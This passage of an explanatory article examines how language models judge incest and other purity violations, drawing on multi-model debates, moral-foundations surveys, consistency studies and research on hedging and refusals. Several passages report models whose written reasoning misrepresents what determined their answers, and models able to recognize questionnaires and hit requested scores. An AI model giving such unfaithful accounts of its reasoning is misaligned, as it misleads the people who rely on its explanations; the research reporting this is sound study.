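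Six models took part in three Opper debates about incest: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI and Sonar Pro from Perplexity. The first debate, *is incest morally wrong?*, set no conditions. The second was *is incest morally wrong? assume all parties are consenting adults using protection*. The third, *Is incest itself immoral?*, added the word "itself" and also set no conditions.

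| Question | Voted "wrong" | Voted "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| No stipulations | All six | None |
| Consenting adults, protection | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5, Sonar Pro |
| Incest "itself" | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5, Sonar Pro |

Without stipulations, a model has to fill in the facts itself, and many real cases of incest involve abuse. Several of the six brought up parents and children. Gemini and Kimi gave doubtful consent as their main reason, and Grok began with genetic disorders. When the second question ruled these problems out, all three changed their votes, as the harm-and-consent principle predicts. Gemini had first argued that family ties make free consent very hard to ensure even between adults. It could drop that argument without contradicting itself, because the argument was a doubt about whether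 people consent, and in the second question their consent was stipulated.

Sonar Pro's change is harder to explain this way. Its first answer had already considered consenting adults, such as relatives who meet again after growing up apart, and had condemned them because incest "perverts the intrinsic purpose of sex and family bonds". That objection is close to an appeal to purity, and it applies even if the adults consent and use contraception. Yet in the second debate Sonar Pro voted "not wrong" and rejected disgust as a basis for morality. In the third it dismissed an appeal to the purpose of sex as begging the question. Sonar Pro's answers contain numbered citations, so it may have drawn on different material each time.

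A yes-or-no vote shows only whether W has passed some threshold. The four models that changed their votes may still have a positive d too small to produce a "yes", and the two that did not may have softened considerably, from "terrible" to "somewhat wrong", without changing the count.

The third debate raises a different doubt about the majority. The question gave the models no facts about consent or contraception, yet the vote was the same as in the second debate. Apparently the word "itself" was enough to make four models set the usual harms aside. They may have been applying a principle consistently, or they may have recognized a philosophy exercise and answered in the style typical of one. In the second debate, Sonar Pro, Grok and Claude all mentioned Haidt or moral dumbfounding, although the question did not. The models know this literature, so their answers may draw on it. However,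 the published arguments come from the second round, so one model may have picked up the reference from another.

Each debate was run only once. Wunderlich writes that an earlier project began after people noticed that the same question about a car wash got different answers on different attempts. That project ran every model ten times. The incest debates also made models choose between two lettered options, which prevented hedging, but lettering can affect the answer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

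The second round lets the models influence one another, though it seems to have changed the arguments more than the votes. In both split debates, five of the six models described themselves as keeping their earlier position, and Kimi did not mention whether it had changed. At least OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced their models with newer versions, so the votes may not reflect how their current models would answer.

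Wunderlich suggests that agreement among five leading models is a stronger signal than any single answer. That agreement is weaker evidence if the models learned from much the same text. In this case, the unanimous verdict also disappeared when someone added one sentence to the question.

### What the dissenters object to

In the debate with stipulations, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were told to assume consent, but both rejected this stipulation and questioned whether relatives can consent freely. They argued that family members form their identities and boundaries together in childhood, amid unequal power and dependence, and that becoming adults does not undo this. Claude rejected the stipulation openly, arguing that nobody can stipulate away the conditions that make such relationships a problem.

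Both models also argued that sex between relatives damages the family and spoils a bond that other people rely on. This argument is consistent with the question, which specified adulthood, consent and protection but not that nobody would be harmed. Gemini accused both models of fighting the hypothetical, a fair criticism of their argument about consent but not of their argument about the family.

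Gemini's separate reply to that second argument was that divorcing a spouse or dating a sibling's former partner can also split a family, yet people do not regard these acts as wrong in themselves. This shows that damage to a family is not enough to make an act wrong. But people who divorce usually have a stronger reason than Julie and Mark, who thought sex might be fun. The dissenters could say that incest is wrong when the reason for it is too weak to justify the risk. Stanley and colleagues propose a similar explanation for human verdicts.

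Some of the disagreement may come from the models answering about different relatives. None of the three questions mentions siblings. GPT-5.4's references to highly unequal roles fit a parent and an adult child much better than Julie and Mark, two college students on vacation. Grok, which took the other side, used adult siblings as its example of true equals. A question that named Julie and Mark might have split the models differently.

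GPT-5.4 also argued that a moral rule can be justified because a class of acts is dangerous, even if a particular act in that class is not. In the debate without stipulations, it had already conceded that there might be rare exceptions. This position is coherent, but it makes GPT-5.4's vote ambiguous, because a rule against incest may be worth keeping even if Julie and Mark did nothing wrong.

Claude made a similar argument when it warned that approving of incest under conditions that are nearly impossible to verify would help people hide exploitation. If that is true, it is a good reason not to announce that incest is fine, but not a reason to think that the people in the hypothetical case acted wrongly.

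Claude also suggested that strong intuitions against incest may contain wisdom that is easier to feel than to put into words, which is nearly Kass's argument about repugnance. This is the closest either model came to condemning the act without naming a harm or a duty. In the third debate, both models denied that their case rested on disgust, but a model's account of its reasons may not reflect what produced its answer.

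The two dissenting models' verdicts may depend on an estimate that family members rarely consent freely, despite the stipulation. Or the models may condemn incest as such and cite harm because post-training has taught them that harm is a respectable reason and disgust is not. Both explanations may be partly true.

Another Opper debate, about whether any age gap between legal adults is too large, offers a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok sided with adult autonomy and consent, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro argued that very large gaps create an inherent imbalance of power. Claude's distrust of consent therefore seems specific to families, rather than extending to every case where one adult may have more power than the other. Its reason, given in the incest debate, was that power within a family begins at birth, whereas an employee first meets a boss as an adult. A researcher could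 test this by asking Claude about siblings who grew up apart, since the reason should not apply to them.

The same method works for the other reasons the two models gave. For each one, a researcher can rewrite the story so that the reason no longer applies and see whether the verdict changes.

| Ground the model gives | Change that removes it |
|---|---|
| A shared childhood makes consent doubtful | Different families raised the siblings, who met at thirty |
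| Other relatives suffer | The siblings have no surviving family |
| Sex spoils an existing family bond | They had no relationship before they became lovers |
| A permissive rule would protect abusers | Ask about this act and about the general rule separately |

The researcher should ask for ratings rather than votes, because a vote can stay at "wrong" while the rating falls from 9 to 5. The researcher should also make the changes together as well as one at a time, because the verdict may rest on several grounds, each sufficient by itself, and removing only one would then leave it unchanged. If the rating stays high after all the changes, the verdict must rest on something other than the grounds the model gave, such as a purity-like objection to sex between blood relatives or a bare rule against incest.

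A comparison case without the taboo would also help. Suppose two lifelong friends willingly sleep together one night, risking a friendship that both their families depend on. If a model condemns siblings for risking an important relationship, it should have some objection to what the friends did. If it doesn't, the risk is probably not why it condemns the siblings.

The debates happen to provide a small part of this evidence. In its first answer, Claude gave four reasons against incest: compromised consent, psychological harm, birth defects and damage to the family as an institution. The second question ruled out birth defects and was meant to rule out the problem of consent. Claude dropped birth defects, defended its doubts about consent and kept its vote. GPT-5.4 had not mentioned genetic risk, so the stipulation about protection removed none of its reasons. Both models could still object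 on the grounds of psychological and family harm, so their unchanged votes are compatible with either interpretation.

### Dumbfounding in models

Researchers usually detect dumbfounding when a person admits to having no reason. A chatbot seldom does this, because it can almost always produce another argument. GPT-4 gave a justification in the chicken case both before and after the counterargument. The AI Roundtable requires every answer to include a vote and the reasoning for it, according to Wunderlich.

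McHugh and colleagues note that people are also generally skilled at rationalizing and can often avoid being dumbfounded altogether. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* attributes people's difficulty with taboo acts to how rarely anyone discusses them. If that is right, models should have less difficulty, because their training text very probably includes long arguments about Julie and Mark.

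A model can therefore answer fluently and still be dumbfounded, if its reasons have no connection with its verdict. Bonnay and Enguehard tried to test for this connection in GPT-4. They gave the model its own justifications and asked it, in the role of a sociologist, to predict how harshly someone who gave them would rate the act. The predictions correlated highly with the model's original ratings, and Bonnay and Enguehard took this as evidence that its judgments and reasons are coherent.

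The test shows that the justifications match the ratings in severity, but justifications written after the rating was chosen would match too. If a paragraph calls an act perverse and unacceptable in any culture, that wording is enough to predict a high rating, however good or bad the arguments are. A stricter test would remove the harsh adjectives and predict the ratings from the reasons alone. Accurate predictions would then show that the reasons fit the ratings, but they still wouldn't show that the reasons led to them.

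*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* compares the reasons models state with the choices they make. The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Heinz's and the trolley problem, and collected more than 600 answers. In some prompts they asked for a direct answer, in others for step-by-step reasoning, and in others for a response as a moral philosopher. Another language model then sorted the reasoning into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to abstract principles. Eighty-six percent of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with about 20 percent in the paper's human reference distribution.

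For most models, the stage of the reasoning was associated with the choice of action. The association was 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). But some models repeatedly used the language of stage 5 or 6 to defend a choice typical of stage 3 or 4. This mismatch, which the researchers call "moral decoupling", was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers suggest that post-training teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that maturity implies, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

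These results are weaker evidence about dumbfounding than they may seem, partly because none of the six dilemmas concerns a harmless taboo. Kohlberg classified the structure of a person's argument, not the choice it supported, and someone at any stage can argue for or against Heinz stealing the drug. A mismatch between a choice and the stage of its justification is therefore not a contradiction, whereas condemning an act as harmful and then admitting that it is harmless would be. The researchers also concede that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what post-training rewards, so high scores may partly reflect the scoring system.

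The paper also cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which showed that the reasoning a model writes out can misrepresent what determined its answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found the same in models trained specifically to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. A model that condemns Julie and Mark could likewise explain its verdict in terms of family trust when some other feature of the story had determined it.

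A useful test of dumbfounding in models can therefore ignore puzzlement and admissions. A model is dumbfounded in a functional sense if its verdict stays the same after a researcher has removed every reason it gives, and it responds by finding new reasons or repeating the verdict. The story itself must remove the reasons, because an interviewer's insistence can make a person or a model abandon a reason that still applies. A model that keeps answering "not wrong" after the story removes the consent it cited would also count as dumbfounded.

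GPT-4's rating of the chicken case nearly meets this definition, since it stayed at 89 after the model had conceded there was no clear victim. But GPT-4 still had its points about self-respect and nature, which count as reasons on a purity-based view. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not meet the definition, because nobody ruled out their argument about damage to the family. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on the models released that autumn.

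## How models rate purity violations in surveys

Researchers have tested models on only a few of the classic taboo stories. They have far more data on the Moral Foundations Vignettes, because a model can rate a hundred one-sentence violations in minutes. An average purity score from such a survey can show whether a model condemns purity violations at all, and how severely, compared with people and with its own ratings of cruelty, cheating or disloyalty. But none of the vignettes describes a private, consensual and harmless act, so we can't infer from the score how a model would judge Julie and Mark.

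In 2022, Fraser and colleagues used moral foundations theory to probe Delphi, an early system built to give moral verdicts. Almeida and colleagues later gave four models released in 2023 a questionnaire about which considerations matter to right and wrong. All four gave less weight to loyalty than people did, and all except Llama 2 gave significantly less weight to purity.

### Ratings compared with people's

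Kirgis gave the 116 vignettes to 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now well behind current systems. Kirgis sent each vignette in a separate request, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The models rated each act on the same 0-to-4 scale that Clifford and colleagues had used with people.

Most models answered each question ten times, and Kirgis averaged the answers. For xAI's models and for OpenAI's models without built-in reasoning, Kirgis could see the probabilities of the three most likely answers and weight the ratings by them. For example, a model that gives a probability of 0.7 to the answer 3, 0.2 to 2 and 0.1 to 4 scores 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.9.

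For each company and each foundation, Kirgis then calculated how far the models were from the human average:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (s − h)

Here s is the models' rating of a vignette, h is its average human rating, and n is the number of vignettes. A negative Δ means the models were more lenient than people. On average, people rated the man with the chicken 3.0, the cousins' wedding 2.7 and the sex doll 1.5. A model that rated them 3, 2 and 1 would have a Δ of (0 − 0.7 − 0.5) / 3 = −0.4.

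On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. In moral foundations theory, this pattern is associated with American liberals. Even so, the models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did.

The models' leniency toward impure acts did not come from mistaking them for merely strange ones. Most of the models rated odd but innocent acts, such as using an old rotary phone, at about 0. Only the Grok and Meta models rated these acts as severely as people did, or more so, and the human average was just 0.2.

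Models that were harsh about loyalty and authority tended to be harsh about purity too, as the theory predicts. But purity ratings also rose with care ratings, which the theory doesn't predict. Kirgis suspects this is because every developer tries to keep its models from producing toxic content. Some models may also be harsher than others about everything, or may treat a purity violation as a kind of harm. We can't tell from averages which explanation is right.

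Kirgis also found that more capable models differ more from people. Kirgis placed each model on a statistical map according to its ratings on all the foundations. For almost every company, the larger and newer models lay farther from the human average than the smaller and older ones. They had moved toward lower ratings for loyalty and authority and higher ratings for care, fairness and liberty. Kirgis does not name purity among the foundations that shifted, so the finding doesn't establish that models become more lenient about purity as they improve.

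### Ratings in repeated runs

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, tested whether models give the same ratings when asked repeatedly. They typed 90 of the vignettes into the public chat windows of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3. They did this five times, in a different random order each time, and asked for a rating and a one-sentence explanation without hedging. They report using a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, although public chat windows don't normally offer it.

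The average purity rating ranged from 2.36 for Gemini to 2.92 for DeepSeek, with Grok at 2.58 and Mistral at 2.74. The 90 vignettes appear to be the set that Clifford and colleagues recommend, in which the ten Sanctity items have a human average of 2.83. By that estimate, Gemini was about half a point more lenient than people and Grok a quarter of a point. Mistral was just below the human average and DeepSeek just above it, but both were within a tenth of a point, too close to tell whether they differ from people. All four averages fall between "somewhat wrong" and "very wrong", so none of these models treats every purity violation as a private matter.

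Oliver and colleagues also compared the individualizing foundations with the binding ones. Every model rated violations of care and fairness as worse, by between 0.53 points (Grok) and 0.93 points (Claude). But the combined "binding" score understates how severely the models rated purity violations, because it includes loyalty, which had the lowest average of any foundation, at 1.50. Purity violations scored significantly higher than loyalty violations, and Oliver and colleagues list no significant difference between purity and either care or fairness.

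Purity ratings were also the most stable. The stability score, from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of the variation in ratings due to differences between vignettes rather than between runs. For purity, it ranged from 0.60 for Gemini to 0.90 for Grok, with the other four models above 0.8. For loyalty, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.57.

Part of this difference comes from the way the measure works. Suppose the variance in a model's ratings between runs is 0.1 for every foundation. If its ratings of different purity items have a variance of 1.0, its stability for purity is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.1) = 0.91. If its ratings of different loyalty items have a variance of 0.1, its stability for loyalty is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5. A foundation whose items receive very different ratings will therefore seem more stable.

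The models seem to have firm views about particular purity violations that differ sharply from one violation to the next. Grok's and Mistral's most common purity rating was 4, the maximum, yet their averages were well below 3, so they must have rated some of the ten items very leniently.

### How models explain their purity ratings

Oliver and colleagues also checked whether each explanation fit the foundation that the vignette was written to violate. They collected 2,700 explanations and used a program to count the words associated with each foundation. The program labeled each explanation with the foundation whose words appeared most often, and kept the label in the 1,903 cases where it matched the intended foundation. A statistical classifier trained on those 1,903 explanations then labeled the other 797.

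For purity items, the share of explanations that the program labeled as purity ranged from 22 percent for Mistral to 40 percent for DeepSeek, with an average of 32 percent. For care and fairness, the average was 82 percent. Oliver and colleagues call this share recall, but they also report a recall of 93 percent for purity across all six models combined. A combined share can't be higher than the highest share that goes into it, so the two purity figures cannot both measure recall for the same set of labels.

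Oliver and colleagues attribute the difference to small errors that add up across six categories, but that can't explain a gap within one category. The 93 percent may instead be an accuracy score that also counts the explanations the program correctly left out of the category. Only ten of the 90 vignettes are about purity, so a program that never used the purity label would still classify 89 percent of explanations correctly as purity or not. One that found 32 percent of the purity explanations and made no other mistakes would be right 92.5 percent of the time. That is slightly below 93 percent, so this interpretation remains a guess. GPT-4 similarly detected each moral foundation in Reddit comments with at least 90 percent accuracy in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, mainly because most of the comments did not contain it.

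Or the two figures may describe different stages of the program. The accuracy that goes with the lower figures averages 69 percent over the six models, about the same as the 70 percent of explanations that the word count labeled correctly. The higher figure may come from the complete program, whose overall accuracy was 88 percent. That 88 percent is inflated, because the program decided which labels to keep by checking them against the right answers. On the 797 explanations it had to classify without this help, it was right about 60 percent of the time.

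The lower figures are therefore the better guide, but they have two possible explanations. One is that models may really explain their purity verdicts in other terms. Many of the items allow this, since someone could object to the sex doll because it humiliates the secretary, or to the pizza in the morgue because it is unhygienic. The models' descriptions of themselves also fit this explanation. At the end of each run, Oliver and colleagues asked for a one-sentence summary of the religious outlook in the model's answers, and 24 of the 30 summaries were secular humanist. Secular humanists are unlikely to say that necrophilia defiles the soul, though they may well condemn it for other reasons.

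The program may instead be failing to recognize purity concerns. "This disrespects the dead" expresses one, but a program that counts words could easily mistake "disrespects" for a reference to authority. Fairness is easier to detect because people who object to cheating tend to use words like "cheating" and "unfair". According to *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, even trained human readers often disagree about which moral concern a text expresses, and earlier classifiers scored 0.50 or less on a scale where 1 is perfect.

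Mistral's results suggest that a model that condemns purity violations more harshly doesn't necessarily use more purity language. Its average rating for these violations was well above Gemini's, yet the program labeled only 22 percent of its explanations as purity, compared with 28 percent of Gemini's. Researchers could check whether the models or the program caused these low figures by running the same program on explanations that people wrote for the same ten items. If it labeled most of those as purity, the models would be giving different reasons than people do.

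### Choosing the worse of two violations

Wasson and colleagues asked models to choose between violations instead of rating them. They divided 42 vignettes into six groups of roughly similar severity. Each group had one violation for each of seven principles, with care split into physical and emotional care. They showed each model every possible pair within a group, 126 pairs in all, and asked which violation was morally worse, presenting each pair in both orders. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They could not test Claude because Anthropic does not give researchers the answer probabilities that the method requires.

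When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the groups and both orders, every model except Llama 4 produced a consistent ranking, with physical cruelty worst and disloyalty least bad. GPT-5.2 and Gemini ranked purity violations second worst, while DeepSeek and Grok ranked them third worst, behind liberty violations.

People seem to rank purity about as high as the models do. The human ratings of these 42 vignettes average 3.15 for physical care and 3.13 for purity, the two highest, and 2.1 for loyalty, the lowest. So the averaged choices are not evidence that these four models treat purity as much less important than people do. The models and people differ more over liberty, which is fifth in the human ratings.

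However, the individual choices behind these averages usually changed when the violations appeared in the opposite order. Llama 4 ranked the man with the chicken as the worst of seven violations in one order and the least bad in the other. Grok's ranking of the morgue worker's pizza dropped from second place to last. Both models' rankings almost completely reversed. A model that always picked the first violation would reverse every choice when the order changed, so these reversals suggest that the models were responding more to position than to content.

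Wasson and colleagues therefore call the averaged ranking an artifact. For GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, it matches none or almost none of the rankings the model gave within a single group. But averaging over the two orders is a legitimate way to cancel out a preference for the first or second position. The result gives some evidence about content, though it may describe only a weak tendency. Averaging over the six groups is harder to defend, because it combines different acts.

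The ratings from GPT-5.2, the most consistent of the five models, show variation that this averaging removes. In the table, a rank of 1 means the model rated the purity violation the worst of the seven in its group.

| Purity violation | Human rating (0–4) | Rank by human rating | GPT-5.2's rank | GPT-5.2's rank, order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drunk elderly man offers oral sex to anyone in a bar | 3.4 | 3 (tied) | 5 | 6 |
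| A man in a bar watches people having sex with animals on his phone | 3.3 | 2 (tied) | None | None |
| A woman has intimate relations with a dead loved one | 3.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A morgue worker eats pizza off a body | 3.2 | 1 (tied) | 2 | 2 |
| A man has sex with a frozen chicken, then cooks it | 3.0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A gay man in a gay bar offers sex to anyone who buys him a drink | 2.6 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

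GPT-5.2 ranked the acts involving a corpse or a chicken about as high as people did, but it ranked the two offers of sex far lower. The harm-and-consent principle would predict the low ranks, since anyone in either bar can refuse the offer, but not the chicken act's high rank, since that act has no victim. DeepSeek similarly ranked the corpse acts second or third and the offers fifth or lower, with the chicken act in the middle.

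These results bear more directly on consensual acts than any purity average does, but they are only suggestive. Each row describes one vignette, and its rank depends on the six violations that happened to be in the same group. The human ratings are also more than a decade old, and Americans may now be more tolerant of the man in the gay bar. GPT-4's objections to the act with the chicken included food poisoning, so GPT-5.2's ranking of the same act doesn't prove that it condemns the act as impure.

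### Why the three results are compatible

Kirgis found that models are more lenient than people about purity violations. Oliver and colleagues found that models rate these violations fairly severely, and Wasson and colleagues found that models rank them near the top when comparing them with other violations. The findings of Kirgis and of Wasson and colleagues are compatible, because a model can be more lenient than people about purity violations and still consider them worse than most others.

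For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was in both rating studies, gave purity violations an average of 2.36 and loyalty violations 1.42 in the ratings that Oliver and colleagues collected. The human averages are about 2.8 and 2.0. Gemini was roughly half a point more lenient than people on both foundations, but it still rated purity violations almost a full point above loyalty violations. Given these ratings, it should usually choose the purity violation if it has to pick the worse of the two.

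Purity also had the most stable ratings in one study but the least consistent rank in the other. Some of this difference comes from the methods, since a model that rates one act at a time can't favor an act for coming first in a pair. The rest probably comes from differences between the purity items. If a model always rates necrophilia near 4 and an offer of sex in a bar near 1, its ratings will be very stable from run to run, but the rank of "purity" will depend on which item is in the group.

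The models' leniency toward purity violations also fits the preprint on the dead dog, in which later models judged harmless taboo stories slightly less harshly than people did.

### Whether human surveys work on models

Psychologists check a questionnaire by testing whether its scores predict what people do. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this for 17 models with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two questionnaires on sexism and racism. For purity, they compared each model's score with the advice it gave on dilemmas from Reddit forums. GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld purity. Purity scores were at best a weak predictor of whether it did. The sexism and racism questionnaires did worse. Models that scored lowest on these tended to behave in more sexist or racist ways when they wrote reference letters or recommended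 neighborhoods.

This is a serious problem for predicting a chatbot's behavior from its survey answers, but less so for finding out what verdicts models give. A model can call an act wrong without advising a stranger against it. GPT-5, for example, condemned the questionable acts in the dead-dog preprint but often helped with them. Asking about concrete acts may also work better than asking about abstract values. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the questionnaire about values and the vignettes about acts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes the result as a gap between the models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments.

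Jung and colleagues also reworded the items and found that most models were about as consistent as people. But many models changed their answers when the answer options were listed in reverse. On the sexism questionnaire, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 percent of its answers. A scale that always runs from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", as in Kirgis's survey, could therefore push a model's ratings up or down.

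Models may also recognize the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 21 models and four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models almost always identified which trait or value an item measures, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. When the researchers removed the most important word from an item, the models restored it 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models which score to aim for, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers would miss it by about two.

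The missing-word test is the best evidence of memorization. A model's knowing what an item measures proves little, because a reader who has never seen a question about disgusting acts can still guess that it concerns purity. A model that can produce a target score on request doesn't necessarily aim for one when nobody asks. The rewording test is evidence against memorization, since Jung and colleagues wrote new versions that no model had seen in training, and most models still gave much the same answers. Han and colleagues did not test the vignettes, which have been public since 2015, so models may have read them along with the human ratings.

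A model's answers also do not vary the way a population's do. Almeida and colleagues collected up to 100 sets of answers from each model and measured the typical spread around the average for each question. The spread was 1.23 points for people, but only 0.74 for Claude 2.1 and 0.79 for GPT-4. Gemini Pro was the exception, at 1.59. A hundred answers from one model are therefore more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people. A model that always rates the cousins' wedding 3 is close to the human average, even though its rating does not reflect the view of the 16 percent of people who said the wedding was not morally wrong.

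A high correlation with human ratings doesn't show that a model agrees with people. If people rate three acts 4, 5 and 6 out of 10 and a model rates them 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the ratings differ by three points on two of the acts. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a real case. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, to predict how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and compared the predictions with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the predictions were clearly off for 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

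Across the 60 situations, one model also used only nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. Some clumping is expected, because a single answer is usually a round number, while an average over many people can take almost any value. But it means that a model may give the same score to two acts that people judge quite differently. The results of Almeida and colleagues likewise show that a high correlation doesn't rule out significant differences. Claude 2.1's answers to the questionnaire correlated with people's at more than 0.8, yet differed significantly from them on 11 of the 15 questions.

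Finally, these surveys present each act without any context, whereas a chatbot usually knows something about the person asking. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested whether this matters in two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In 12,000 conversations, a user mentioned their profession once and talked about work in neutral terms, then asked how wrong an act was on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law differed by up to 36 points between professions, while Gemini's ratings for killing stayed close to 99.5.

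The acts came from a list of ten general moral rules, none of them about purity. But the largest shifts were for acts whose wrongness is debatable, as it clearly is for consensual taboo acts. A model might therefore judge Julie and Mark differently depending on whether the person asking seems to be a priest or a sex therapist, and a survey that gives no hint of who is asking would not detect the difference.

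## Hedging, refusing and when a model should give a verdict

A model that has to answer with a number from 0 to 4 will nearly always give one, even if it would have avoided judging the same act in conversation. Surveys that require a rating are therefore of little use for measuring how often models decline to judge. Studies that let models answer freely do record replies that decline to judge, but often group them with replies that contain a verdict.

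### Four kinds of reply

Someone who asks a model whether Julie and Mark did anything wrong might get any of these replies.

| Kind of reply | Sample reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the topic | "I can't discuss sexual relationships between relatives." | None |
| Surveying views | "Some people see a private choice between two adults. Others think it betrays what a family is." | None |
| Conditional verdict | "If both freely agreed and nobody was hurt, they did nothing wrong." | Not wrong |
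| Verdict with stated uncertainty | "They probably did nothing wrong, but I'm not confident, because I may be underestimating the risk to their relationship." | Probably not wrong |

Only the refusal and the survey of views withhold judgment, since neither tells the reader whether the siblings did wrong. The conditional verdict answers the question because the story supplies the facts needed to tell whether its condition is met. The uncertain verdict also favors one answer, and would withhold judgment only if it treated both answers as equally likely.

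The word "if" doesn't reliably show which kind of reply a model has given. "It was wrong if you believe incest is wrong in itself" is a hedge, because its condition is about the reader's values, so no fact in the story can settle it. "If nobody was hurt, which I doubt" sounds conditional, but the model is rejecting the story's stipulation that nobody was hurt. The best check is to add the story's facts to the reply and see whether a verdict follows.

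Researchers' coding schemes tend to miss this difference. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies to short moral stories from eight models and had another model label what many of the replies asserted. Replies that took both sides and replies that set conditions shared one label, and the researchers left all of them out of the scores. Native speakers also labeled 400 of the replies and disagreed with the model on 18. In all 18 cases the model had chosen the shared label, typically for a reply that took a side and added a reservation. A reply such as "not wrong, if the facts are as stated" could therefore be left out of the results, even though it applies the harm-and-consent principle.

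A model can also express moral disapproval in a refusal without judging the act itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons models gave when they declined harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics 92 percent of the time, while GPT-4o usually gave no reason. A model that called a question about Julie and Mark improper would be criticizing the person who asked, without judging whether the siblings did wrong.

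For this reason it helps to record moralizing separately from refusing. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) defines four labels: refusing a task because of its content or for ethical reasons, adding a warning, moralizing (judging the acts or people beyond what the task requires) and sanitizing (softening explicit details). Three models that applied the labels agreed almost perfectly about refusals and less well about warnings. The researchers set the other two labels aside, so their main results don't measure how often models moralize.

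### How the question creates or hides hedging

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that instructions produce verdicts. The study tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all now well behind current models, on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On a smaller sample, it compared prompts that included a request for a verdict with one that contained only the story.

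When the models received only the story, 21 percent of their replies gave no verdict, compared with 0.2 and 2 percent in two formats that asked for one. Replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38 percent in the standard format to 9 percent when the prompt didn't ask for a judgment. Without such a request, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice.

The 21 percent is approximate because another model sorted the free-form replies into categories. Two people who checked 100 of them chose the same category only 66 percent of the time. They often disagreed over whether a reply meant that nobody was at fault or gave no verdict. That confusion would be serious in the case of Julie and Mark, because the harm-and-consent principle implies that nobody was at fault.

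Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also measured how easily verdicts change. Trivial edits to a story, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as asking again. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. Verdicts matched only 67.6 percent of the time across formats that all asked for a verdict but differed in where the instructions stood or whether the explanation came first.

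Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable. Across four formats, 83 percent of them changed at least once, compared with 41 percent of verdicts that blamed the other person. A permissive answer about Julie and Mark may be similarly unstable. However, the Reddit stories usually include someone with a grievance, which gives a model somebody to blame when its verdict changes, and the siblings' story does not.

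Huang and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of their stories were Moral Foundations Vignettes. The models took a clear side in 85 percent of replies when they could answer in a free-form sentence, 94 percent when the sentence had to begin with a verdict word, and 99 percent when they had to pick a lettered statement.

The forced choices still ranked the stories much as the free sentences did, with a typical correlation of 0.92, so forcing an answer does little to distort a ranking of many acts. But that correlation depends heavily on the difference between plainly bad acts and plainly innocent ones. It doesn't show that a model forced to judge a single disputed act would have freely given the same answer.

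In some settings, models hedge less than people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose between two patients and found that they expressed indecision far less often than people did.

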